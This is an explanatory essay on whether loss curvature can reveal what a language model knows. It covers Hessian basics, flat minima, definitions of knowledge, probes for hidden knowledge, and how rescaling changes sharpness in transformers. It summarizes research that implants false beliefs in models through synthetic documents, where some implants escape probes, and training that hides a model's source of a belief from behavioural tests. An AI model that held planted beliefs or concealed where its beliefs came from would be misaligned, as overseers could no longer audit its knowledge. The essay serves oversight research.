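# Can loss curvature show that a language model knows a claim?

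## What loss curvature is and why it might reveal knowledge

Loss curvature measures how fast a trained model's error grows when someone changes its weights slightly. Weights are the numbers that make up almost all of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. There are often billions of them, and training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. If a small further change makes the predictions much worse, the curvature is high and researchers call the region around those weights sharp; if the predictions hardly change, they call it flat.

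Machine learning researchers have linked flatness to good performance on new data since the 1990s, and engineers monitor curvature to keep training stable. Using curvature to find out what a model knows is a more recent idea. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, hypothesize that facts sit in flat regions and confident errors in sharp ones. If so, measuring the curvature for a single answer could show whether the model knows it, without the evaluator already having the correct answer.

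### A model with two weights

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a given set of data, and curvature describes how the loss bends as the weights change. An example with only two weights is enough to illustrate curvature.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. It has two training examples. Example A has inputs 2 and 2 and right answer 4. Example B has inputs 1 and −1 and right answer 0. The loss on an example is half the squared error. With both weights at 1, the model gets both examples exactly right, so the loss on each is zero.

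Raising both weights to 1.1 changes the prediction on A to 4.4, for a loss of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. B stays right, so the average loss is 0.04. If we instead raise w₁ to 1.1 and lower w₂ to 0.9 from their original values, A stays right and B's prediction is off by 0.2, for a loss of 0.02 and an average of 0.01. Both changes move the weights the same distance, but the first raises the average loss four times as much, so the loss around this point is shaped like a long valley.

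The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. At the bottom of the valley it is zero. At (1.1, 1.1) it is 0.4 for each weight, and training works by stepping against it: subtract a quarter of the gradient and both weights are back at 1. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which record how those slopes change as the weights move. For the average loss of this model its first row is 2.5 and 1.5, its second row 1.5 and 2.5. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of 2021 course notes from the University of Toronto, gives the formula that ties these together. For a small step d away from weights w,

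L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ d·Hd,

where L is the loss, g the gradient and H the Hessian. At the bottom of a valley g vanishes, and the last term alone decides how much a nudge costs.

In some directions, the Hessian scales a step without turning it, and the scaling factor is called an eigenvalue. Multiplying the table by the step (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so one eigenvalue is 4. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the other is 1. The first step points in the valley's steep direction and the second in its gentle one, and the four-to-one ratio matches the nudges above. A model has as many eigenvalues as weights. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss curves upward in that direction, and a negative one means that it curves downward. Grosse notes that large networks have many eigenvalues of zero, because they have more weights than they need and some directions don't affect the loss.

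Researchers can't inspect billions of eigenvalues, so they summarize them with a single number, and "sharpness" is a loose name for any such number. The top eigenvalue (here 4) is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace (here 5) is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it determines how much random noise raises the loss on average. For example, randomly shifting each weight independently by about 0.1 raises the loss by an average of ½ × 0.1² × 5 = 0.025. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the top eigenvalue and warn that other researchers define sharpness differently.

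*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) compares the two Hessian summaries with two other measures: the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, and the largest rise in loss within a set distance of the minimum. For the two-weight model and a distance of 0.1, the largest rise is ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02, so in a simple valley it gives the same information as the top eigenvalue. In a real network, the loss may not keep the shape the Hessian predicts beyond very small steps. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore treats curvature at a point and the increase in loss from a step of finite size as separate measures.

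The top eigenvalue also limits the learning rate, which is the fraction of the gradient that training subtracts at each step. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that plain gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the top eigenvalue. In the example, that limit is 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 of the gradient at (1.1, 1.1) moves both weights to 0.86, further from the bottom than they started.

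Curvature is hard to measure in a large model. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries. Some methods find the top eigenvalue without computing the full matrix, but Kalra and colleagues point out that these can take hundreds of iterations, sometimes fail to converge, and are often incompatible with the fast software that large models run on. Most studies have therefore used models with around ten million weights.

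### Which loss, and a nudge to what

A claim here is a single statement that a model can give as an answer. The loss on a claim is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. If a model is asked who directed *Inception* and assigns "Christopher Nolan" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that claim is about 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. Training minimizes the average of such losses over a large body of text. Grosse shows that the Hessian of this average is the mean of the Hessians of the individual losses.

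An average can hide large differences in curvature. In the two-weight model, A alone has eigenvalues of 8 and 0, and B alone has eigenvalues of 2 and 0, with the nonzero eigenvalues in different directions.

| | Top eigenvalue, nudging the weights | Trace, nudging the weights | Top eigenvalue, nudging the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Example B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 5 | – |

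The bottom row alone doesn't show that A is twice as sharp as the average, or that each example is perfectly flat in one direction. The toy model is also simpler than real ones because both its examples reach their lowest loss at the same weights. Training a real model produces weights that are a compromise between many examples, so they seldom exactly minimize the loss on any particular claim, and the gradient term in the formula doesn't drop out.

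The last column of the table shows curvature with respect to the inputs rather than the weights. A and B are equally sharp when we hold the weights at 1 and nudge the inputs, though A is four times as sharp as B when we nudge the weights. With language models, researchers nudge the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts its input text into. This takes much less computation than working with the Hessian, and Liew and colleagues use it as a stand-in. They argue that a small shift in the embeddings has, to a first approximation, the same effect on the loss as some small shift in the weights of the model's last block.

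In the toy model, raising both of A's inputs by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.2, and raising both weights by 0.05 has the same effect. For B, the same shift in the inputs also moves the prediction by 0.2, but matching it takes changes of 0.1 in the weights, one up and one down. Because the same input change corresponds to larger weight changes for B than for A, the two kinds of curvature can rank the examples differently.

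### Why flat might mean general

The case for flat regions goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* imagines a sender who has a set of inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and a correction for each wrong output, so the receiver can reconstruct every correct output. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed for the weights and corrections. A network that has memorized every training case needs few corrections, but its weights take many bits to send. Hinton and van Camp observed that the total drops sharply if the sender can state some weights very imprecisely without much effect on the predictions.

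Imprecision in the weights is harmless only where the loss is flat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a training method in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). They consider the largest box around a given setting of the weights in which the error stays below a tolerable level. The box's half-width along each weight is the precision that weight needs, and the number of bits needed to describe the weights is the sum of the negative logarithms of the half-widths. Their method lowers the training error and the number of bits together. Their longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997), describes a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error is nearly constant.

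Suppose a network has two weights and the sender tolerates an average loss of up to 0.04. Each weight can then be off by 0.1 in either direction, so sending it takes −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. If the curvature is divided by four, each weight can be off by 0.2, and sending it takes about 2.3 bits. Every fourfold drop in curvature therefore saves one bit per weight, or 125 megabytes in a network with a billion weights.

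A short description should go with good performance on new data because it has no room for the quirks of individual training cases. If it still keeps the corrections small, it must do so through patterns that many cases share, and those patterns are likely to turn up again. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explicitly assume that the training data is informative about the true relation between inputs and outputs, and that a network can capture that relation without getting every weight exactly right.

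Their reasoning is about a whole network and all its training data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give a more mechanical picture of a single example. In what they call a simplified view, a model has memorized one data point exactly. If the input or the weights that handle it are disturbed, the model no longer recognizes the point, and the loss rises sharply. A more general mechanism may survive the same disturbance. Liew and colleagues add that this difference arises because knowledge learned in many contexts rests on redundant features, so the others can still work if one fails.

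### What the answers alone can't show

An overseer is anyone whose job is to check a model, whether they work for the developer or an outside auditor. The obvious way to check what a model knows is to ask it questions and note how confident it is, but this fails when the model is confidently wrong. There are theoretical reasons to expect some confident errors however good the training is.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as phone numbers, which a model has to memorize. They treat the model as a device with limited memory that has to tell a small set of facts from a huge number of plausible falsehoods. By their theorem, a device that accepts every fact needs about 10 bits of memory per fact to wrongly accept only one falsehood in a thousand, and another bit per fact each time that error rate is halved.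 If the falsehoods outnumber the facts by ten thousand to one, a device with 10 bits per fact still accepts about ten falsehoods for every fact.

Guo and Li prove that when a model's memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual logarithmic loss is to give high confidence to all the facts, and to give each falsehood either no confidence or exactly as much as a fact. The proof assumes an idealized setting with perfect data and optimal training. No threshold on confidence can separate facts from the falsehoods that receive the same confidence.

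Asking the model the same question again doesn't help much either. Some detectors sample several answers and look for disagreement, which works well when the model is guessing. This method fails on what Liew and colleagues call "stubborn hallucinations", false answers that the model gives consistently and with high confidence, because the sampled answers agree.

The loss itself has the same limitation. An overseer without an answer key can compute the loss only on the answer the model gave, and an answer with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 whether it is true or false. But two claims with the same loss can differ in how the loss changes nearby. Curvature might help an overseer because it provides information about the model that its answers don't.

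### The argument

To get from a curvature reading to a statement about knowledge takes five premises.

1. **To know a claim is to hold it in a form that generalizes.** Merullo and colleagues describe "Paris is the capital of France" as a specific piece of information that a model has to memorize, but one that isn't tied to any particular sentence in the training data. The premise identifies knowledge with that second property. Since nobody can know a falsehood, it also has to exclude false claims.

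2. **What generalizes sits in flat regions of the loss, and what the model has merely memorized sits in sharp ones.** An overseer uses this backwards: the reading is flat, mere memorization is sharp, so the model has not merely memorized the claim. The step from there to "it generalizes" works only if no third kind of claim can also sit in a flat region.

3. **Flatness is measurable as a property of the model, and not of the coordinates in which someone wrote down its weights.** Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights can change sharpness while every output stays the same, so the choice of measure matters.

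4. **The link holds claim by claim.** The description-length reasoning concerns one network and its total error. An overseer wants to know about one answer.

5. **The reading stays valid when overseers rely on it.** Once a reading decides which models a company releases, developers have a reason to produce models that score well on it. Flatness would have to go on tracking knowledge under that pressure.

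These five premises imply that a flat reading on a claim shows that the model knows it. An overseer might accept the weaker conclusion that a flat reading makes knowledge more likely. That conclusion allows exceptions to each premise but still requires some version of all five.

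## What it means for a model to know a claim

A model may correctly answer "Christopher Nolan" when asked who directed *Inception* without knowing that he did. It could have guessed, or it might name somebody else if the user reworded the question. Under the first premise, knowing a claim means holding it in a form that generalizes. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have other definitions of knowledge, which give different results in some cases that matter to an overseer.

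### True belief for the right reasons

Philosophers usually start from belief and ask what else knowledge requires. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model can meet or fail. On their account, a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. To believe that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it has to give "Berlin" more confidence than "Hamburg" or any other city.

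The philosopher Crispin Sartwell gives the strictest definition. He defines knowledge as true belief, but a model believes a claim only if it also believes whatever follows from the claim and believes nothing that contradicts it. The traditional definition, which goes back at least to Plato, requires a justification instead of these extra conditions. A model could supply one by reasoning correctly from other things it believes, or a researcher could trace the answer to training documents that state it.

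A justified belief can be true by luck. Suppose John looks at a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it's where he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it. Linda Zagzebski's definition of knowledge excludes his belief because it requires people to reach the truth through good intellectual habits and not by accident.

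Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore doesn't know the claim by Sartwell's standard, though it does by the traditional one, because it could explain step by step which features make a platypus a mammal. Many people would get the same mixed result, so Sartwell's standard is probably too strict to help an overseer.

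Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. More than half of each group agreed with Zagzebski's definition. The two groups differed more on whether the language models of 2024 knew anything, with 34% of the computer scientists and 11% of the philosophers saying yes.

A reasonable compromise is that a model knows a claim if the claim is true, the model believes it, and the belief comes from a reliable source, such as accurate documents or sound reasoning. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can routinely trace a model's answer back to its source.

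Even showing that a model believes a claim is hard. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model acts on it. The paper draws on experiments that show the limits of relying on any one criterion alone. Curvature isn't one of the four. Low curvature shows at most that an answer survives small changes to the weights. It doesn't show whether the model's other answers fit with that answer or whether the model ever acts on it.

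### Right answers to every version of the question

Researchers who can't look inside a model have to define what it knows by its answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separates those a model encodes from those it knows. A model encodes a fact if it usually answers correctly in at least one of two tests that begin with the original Wikipedia passage. It knows the fact if it usually answers each of four questions correctly without the passage. Two of these questions follow the order of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). "Usually" means in more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts.

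This is close to the first premise. If a model encodes a fact but doesn't know it, it holds the fact in a form tied to a particular text. Such facts are common. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer immediately they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly as large a share of the facts from the least visited pages (94.5%) as from the most visited (99.5%). Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited.

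Rewording a question made no significant difference in these tests, but reversing it did, as did letting the models reason before they answered. In models built for reasoning, reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The same weights can therefore count as knowing a fact in one setting and not in another, so an overseer comparing curvature with knowledge has to choose a setting first.

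Unlike Calderon and colleagues, some researchers who edit models test what follows from a fact. If they change a model so that Lionel Messi plays for a new team, they check that its answers about his league and country of residence change too. With such questions added to the behavioural definition, a model knows a claim if it correctly answers questions about the claim across wordings and directions, and questions about what follows from it.

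### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A model may also hold an answer that it never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and some way of scoring answers,

K(q) = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

A model knows a fact perfectly if K is 1 for every wording of the question. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives the answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize right answers from the numbers a model computes while processing text. If an internal score gives a higher K than any external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

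One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ordered three of the pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. The probe ordered all eight correctly.

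A random ordering of those six answers would do as well one time in fifteen, so this case alone proves little. The full study, which covers about 1,700 questions and three models with 1,000 sampled answers per question, is better evidence. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in the 1,000 samples.

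Ranking an answer first is weaker than believing it. In the bus example, the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo", only an 8% chance of being right, ahead of "BMW Group" at 6.5%. Training the probe also required about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so an overseer would need an answer key to build one.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for unstated answers without a probe. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it ranks its whole vocabulary before choosing each token. A model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state may also rank "Olympia" highly. They gave nine open models questions about general knowledge, films and books, and checked whether the right answer appeared among the k highest-ranked tokens. On general knowledge, Llama 3 8B's first choice was right 17.2% of the time.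 The right answer was among its top five tokens 57.9% of the time according to the main text, but at most 48.3% according to the detailed results. It was among the top 100 about 90% of the time.

These numbers overstate what the model knows. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Chris" would count for Christopher Nolan even though it could begin the name of any other Christopher. With a hundred tries, a three-character match could easily happen by chance.

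Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing. The prompt allowed models to answer "unsure". When a model did so, they removed that option, added the best remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular general-knowledge subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. But Mistral 7B's rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%, and any model that has to answer will sometimes guess right.

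People often notice when they know a word but can't produce it, which psychologists call the tip-of-the-tongue state. Asking a model whether it is in that state may not work. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) cites research in which models' reports about themselves were narration after the fact.

### What resembles knowledge

A model can be confident in a claim without knowing it, or know it without being confident, as happened with the Volvo bus. Being correct isn't enough for knowledge either, since a guess can be correct.

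Memorization is harder to separate from knowledge because researchers use the word in several ways, as *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some mean that a model reproduces training text word for word. Others mean that it gets something right only because a particular text was in the training data, or that it fails on altered versions of familiar problems. A model can give a stranger's date of birth only because some text stated it, but it need not repeat that text verbatim and may answer correctly however the question is worded.

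Entrenchment is how hard it is to change a model's answer by argument, instruction or further training. Well-known facts are usually entrenched, but falsehoods can be too, and researchers have produced entrenched falsehoods on purpose.

### False facts that researchers implanted

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In the most successful method, another language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these together with ordinary web text. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in Llama's instructions and editing its weights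 directly.

To see how deeply the model believed a fact, they first checked whether it used the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about commercial kitchen safety and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false and asking what it actually believed, and by having a second model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they applied probes they had trained to tell true statements from false ones.

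The models trained on documents used the false facts in these tasks and mostly defended them under pressure, except for the most absurd ones. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, reasoning for longer made almost no difference. Models that had only read the fact in their instructions also used it, but often gave it up when challenged. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout.

The probes generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model, with probes they had trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

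The models trained on documents might only have been pretending to believe the false facts. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did so when asked simple questions but performed poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning, unlike the models trained on documents. This is good evidence against simple pretence, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) still treats role-play as a concern and argues that checking whether a model believes an implanted claim is much the same problem as checking any other belief.

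Training a model to appear to believe something makes that problem worse. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to adopt whatever false fact its prompt contained. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. A readout of its internal activity showed little sign that it was treating the facts as false, but it abandoned them more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source, which they warn makes their behavioural tests harder to trust.

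Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's ability to apply the fact elsewhere. This is the most important result for curvature because Liew and colleagues expect true facts to be flat for the same reason, that they appear in varied contexts. A false fact in 40,000 varied documents has the same kind of support, so by their reasoning it should be flat too, and an overseer who relied on curvature would mistake it for knowledge.

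### Six hard cases

Liew and colleagues trace confident errors to sparse or noisy data and expect low-confidence errors to sit in unstable regions, where the loss still slopes or curves very unevenly. The last column of the table applies their reasoning to how the model got each answer. We left out whether the answer is true because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know that.

| Case | True belief from a reliable source | Right answers across questions | Right answer ranked first internally | Predicted curvature |
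|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure person's birthday, given correctly | Known, if the source was reliable | Known, if the answer holds up across questions | Known, if the true date beats the others | Sharp, because few texts state it |
| A popular misconception that the model repeats | Not known | Not known | Not known, if the misconception ranks first | Flat, because many varied texts repeat it |
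| A false fact implanted through many varied documents | Not known | Not known, though the answers are consistent | Not known, if the false version ranks first | Flat, for the same reason |
| A lucky guess | Not known | Usually not known, because luck seldom repeats | Can pass by chance | Unstable at low confidence, but flat if a general habit produced the guess |
| A sum worked out on the spot | Known, if the method is reliable | Known | Known, if the scoring follows the working | Flat, because the same method serves many sums |
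| A true claim that the model holds but doesn't state | Unclear, because the model's stated confidence is low | Not known | Known | No reading, because the overseer measures the stated answer |

The lucky guess shows that holding an answer in a general form isn't enough for knowledge. A model that has never come across a certain British company might say that its head office is in London. That guess is often right, and the model may repeat it however anyone words the question. The loss could also be flat around that answer, since the model learned the habit of answering "London" from a great many examples. The model has generalized this habit without knowing anything about the company.

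A sum worked out on the spot is different because the general method produces the right answer. Calderon and colleagues distinguish such answers from recalled facts, and warn that relying on inference for facts a model hasn't encoded may encourage hallucinations. An overseer may be able to tell computed answers from recalled ones without curvature. Hong and colleagues compared models' internal activity on questions that need reasoning or memory, and found a single direction in that activity that separates the two kinds. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along that direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the amount of reasoning it needed, as rated by GPT-4o.

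For the Volvo bus, an overseer using Liew and colleagues' method would measure curvature on "BMW", the model's answer. Measuring every candidate wouldn't solve the problem, because the model assigns "Volvo Buses" almost no probability. The loss on that answer is therefore far from a minimum, and an argument about flat minima doesn't apply to it.

### Facts that a model can only memorize

A model can know a fact by memorizing it, and birthdays are the clearest example. A model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from anything else it has learned. If it knows the year, a random guess at the day is right about one time in 365. A model that gets most such birthdays right must have stored them, at about 8.5 bits each. It knows them as a person knows a friend's phone number after memorizing it. An overseer who took sharpness as a sign of ignorance would wrongly reject many true answers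 about obscure subjects.

The word "generalize" also has two meanings here. The first premise is plausible only if it means generalizing from one question about a claim to other questions about the same claim. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's case for flat minima is about generalizing from the training data to new data. A model that knows a person's birthday can answer new questions about that person, but other people's birthdays don't help it find the date. The description-length argument therefore gives no reason to expect the loss to be flat for a known birthday, because no shared pattern shortens the birthday's description.

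Repetition might flatten the loss around even an arbitrary claim. If seeing a claim in varied contexts has this effect, the loss should be flatter for a celebrity's birthday than for an obscure person's, although both dates are equally arbitrary and a model may know both. Curvature would then indicate how widely a claim appeared in the training data, which is related to knowledge but isn't the same thing.

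A model can know a claim only if the claim is true, and no measurement of the model's weights can establish that. Developers could train two models in exactly the same way on exactly the same text, one in a world where Indonesia really did withdraw its application to BRICS and the other in a world where somebody invented the reports. The models would have identical weights, so the claim would have the same loss and curvature in both, but only the first model could know it.

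Curvature could still be evidence of truth if false claims usually appear in fewer or less consistent training texts than true ones. This is plausible for a date garbled in a single document and much less plausible for a popular misconception, and it fails when someone deliberately spreads a falsehood through many varied sources.

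## The same model can be written with different curvature

An engineer can often change a network's weights without changing what the network does. For example, doubling the weights that lead into a layer and halving the weights that lead out of it may leave every prediction the same. Such a change, called a reparameterization, usually changes the curvature. Dinh and colleagues used this to show that a good network can be arbitrarily sharp. Their result casts doubt on the third premise, that flatness is a property of the model and not of how its weights are written.

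### Rescaling two layers

A simple example is a model that multiplies its input x by two weights and predicts w₁w₂x. Suppose it has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the example exactly.

The prediction changes at a rate of w₂ as w₁ changes, and at a rate of w₁ as w₂ changes. When the error is zero, the curvature along each weight is the square of the corresponding rate, so the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂².

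| w₁ | w₂ | Prediction | Curvature along w₁ | Curvature along w₂ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

Both rows describe the same function, so the two versions will perform equally well on any new data. But the second version is fifty times as sharp as the first when sharpness is measured by the trace.

Real networks have a nonlinear step between layers. One common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input grows by a positive factor a, its output grows by a too, and dividing the next layer's weights by a cancels the change. For a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ on either side of a ReLU,

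L(W₁, W₂) = L(aW₁, W₂/a).

After the rescaling, a step in the first layer has the effect that a step 1/a as long had before. Slopes in that layer therefore shrink by a factor of a. Second derivatives pick up the factor twice and shrink by a². In the second layer the slopes grow by a and the second derivatives by a². If H₁₁ is the block of the Hessian for the first layer, H₂₂ the block for the second, and H₁₂ the block that mixes them, then

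H₁₁ becomes H₁₁/a², H₂₂ becomes a²H₂₂, and H₁₂ stays the same.

This derivation doesn't assume that the weights minimize the loss, so it applies both to the average loss and to the loss on a single claim, which is seldom at its minimum.

Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some choice of a makes both the top eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. Ignoring a few large eigenvalues doesn't help much. In a network with many layers, each layer can have its own factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1. The right factors make nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues large at once, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer.

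Measures that don't use the Hessian have a similar problem. One such measure is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the current weights, say 0.1. At (1, 1) that rise is about 0.011. At (0.1, 10), a step of 0.1 can take w₁ to zero, where the model predicts 0 for every input and the loss is 0.5. The general proof also shrinks one layer until a step within the fixed distance can reduce all its weights to zero.

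The volume of the region where the loss stays low has a different problem. In the example, that region extends forever along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Dinh and colleagues show that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, except those where a whole layer is zero, so it can't be used to compare those minima. They found no comparable problem with a version of the largest rise that searches only a random subset of directions, at least for ordinary ReLU networks.

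The endless curve also explains some of the zeros among a network's eigenvalues. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) points out that each neuron in a one-layer ReLU network has its own scale. A network with a thousand neurons therefore has at least a thousand directions that are flat only because the weights are redundant. Those directions aren't evidence that the network has learned anything robustly.

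### Easier to sharpen than to flatten

Rescaling can sharpen a network without limit, but it can flatten it only so far. If P and Q are the traces of the two layers' blocks, the trace after rescaling is

P/a² + a²Q,

which never falls below 2√(PQ). In the two-weight example the floor is 2, and the model reaches it when the weights are equal. Rescaling can take (10, 0.1) down to that floor but no further.

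So any network that generalizes well can be rescaled into a sharp one that computes the same function, which refutes the claim that sharp networks must generalize badly. But rescaling can't make every network that generalizes badly very flat. Whether flat networks generalize well therefore remains open, and that question is closer to what an overseer needs to know.

That gap closes if the network uses weight normalization, a training technique that stores a set of weights as a length and a separate vector v. Only the direction of v matters, so multiplying v by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, and no other layer has to shrink to compensate. A nudge of fixed size now turns v only a tenth as far, so the curvature with respect to v drops by a factor of 100. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum has equivalents that are as flat or as sharp as one likes with respect to v.

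They also allow any smooth change of coordinates. Someone could stretch the coordinates around one minimum and squeeze them around another, so that the flatter one becomes the sharper. The problem is worse for a single claim, because the model need not be at a minimum of the loss on that claim. Away from a minimum, a nonlinear change of coordinates adds a term to the Hessian that depends on the gradient.

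Rescaling a model's layers can change its weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), but both are stated in the same ordinary coordinates. Rescaling therefore avoids the fair objection that almost no quantity stays the same under arbitrary changes of coordinates. The description-length argument for flat minima also gives a reason to rule out contrived coordinates, but not rescaling, because a sender would have to use extra bits to explain such coordinates to the receiver.

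The description-length argument mostly still holds after rescaling. Suppose each weight in (1, 1) can be off by 10%. After rescaling to (10, 0.1), the weights can be off by 1 and 0.01, which is still 10% of each, so the sender needs the same number of significant digits. Dinh and colleagues trace the whole problem to the fact that flatness depends on the coordinates, while the quantity behind Hinton and van Camp's argument doesn't. Some later measures of sharpness try to remove this dependence, for instance by changing each weight in proportion to its size.

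One experiment suggests that flatness gained by moving between equivalent weights matters little. In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) moved networks to flatter points with the same loss. This had a negligible effect on the loss on held-out data.

### The same freedom in a transformer

Rescaling also works in the many language models that don't use ReLUs. It works wherever two sets of weights multiply each other with nothing nonlinear between them, and transformers, the architecture behind language models, have many such pairs.

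Much of a transformer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute a query and a key for each token, and scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other. It then uses the scores to mix a third set of numbers, the values, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every score the same.

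| Part of the transformer | Change that leaves the outputs the same | Can it change the trace or top eigenvalue? |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices of a head | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c | Yes |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c | Yes |
| Gated layer | Multiply the weights that scale one channel by c and divide the weights that read the channel by c | Yes |
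| Gain of a normalization layer | Multiply the gain by c and divide the weights that read it by c | Yes |
| Numbers passed from layer to layer | Put them in a different order everywhere at once | No |
| Input to a LayerNorm | Add the same amount to every number | No |

Attention heads allow more than simple scaling. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows the same freedom for values and outputs, where only the product of the two matrices affects what the head does. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, which rules out most of these changes to queries and keys, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that simple scaling is still possible. In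 models where several query heads share one key head, those query heads must also share a scale.

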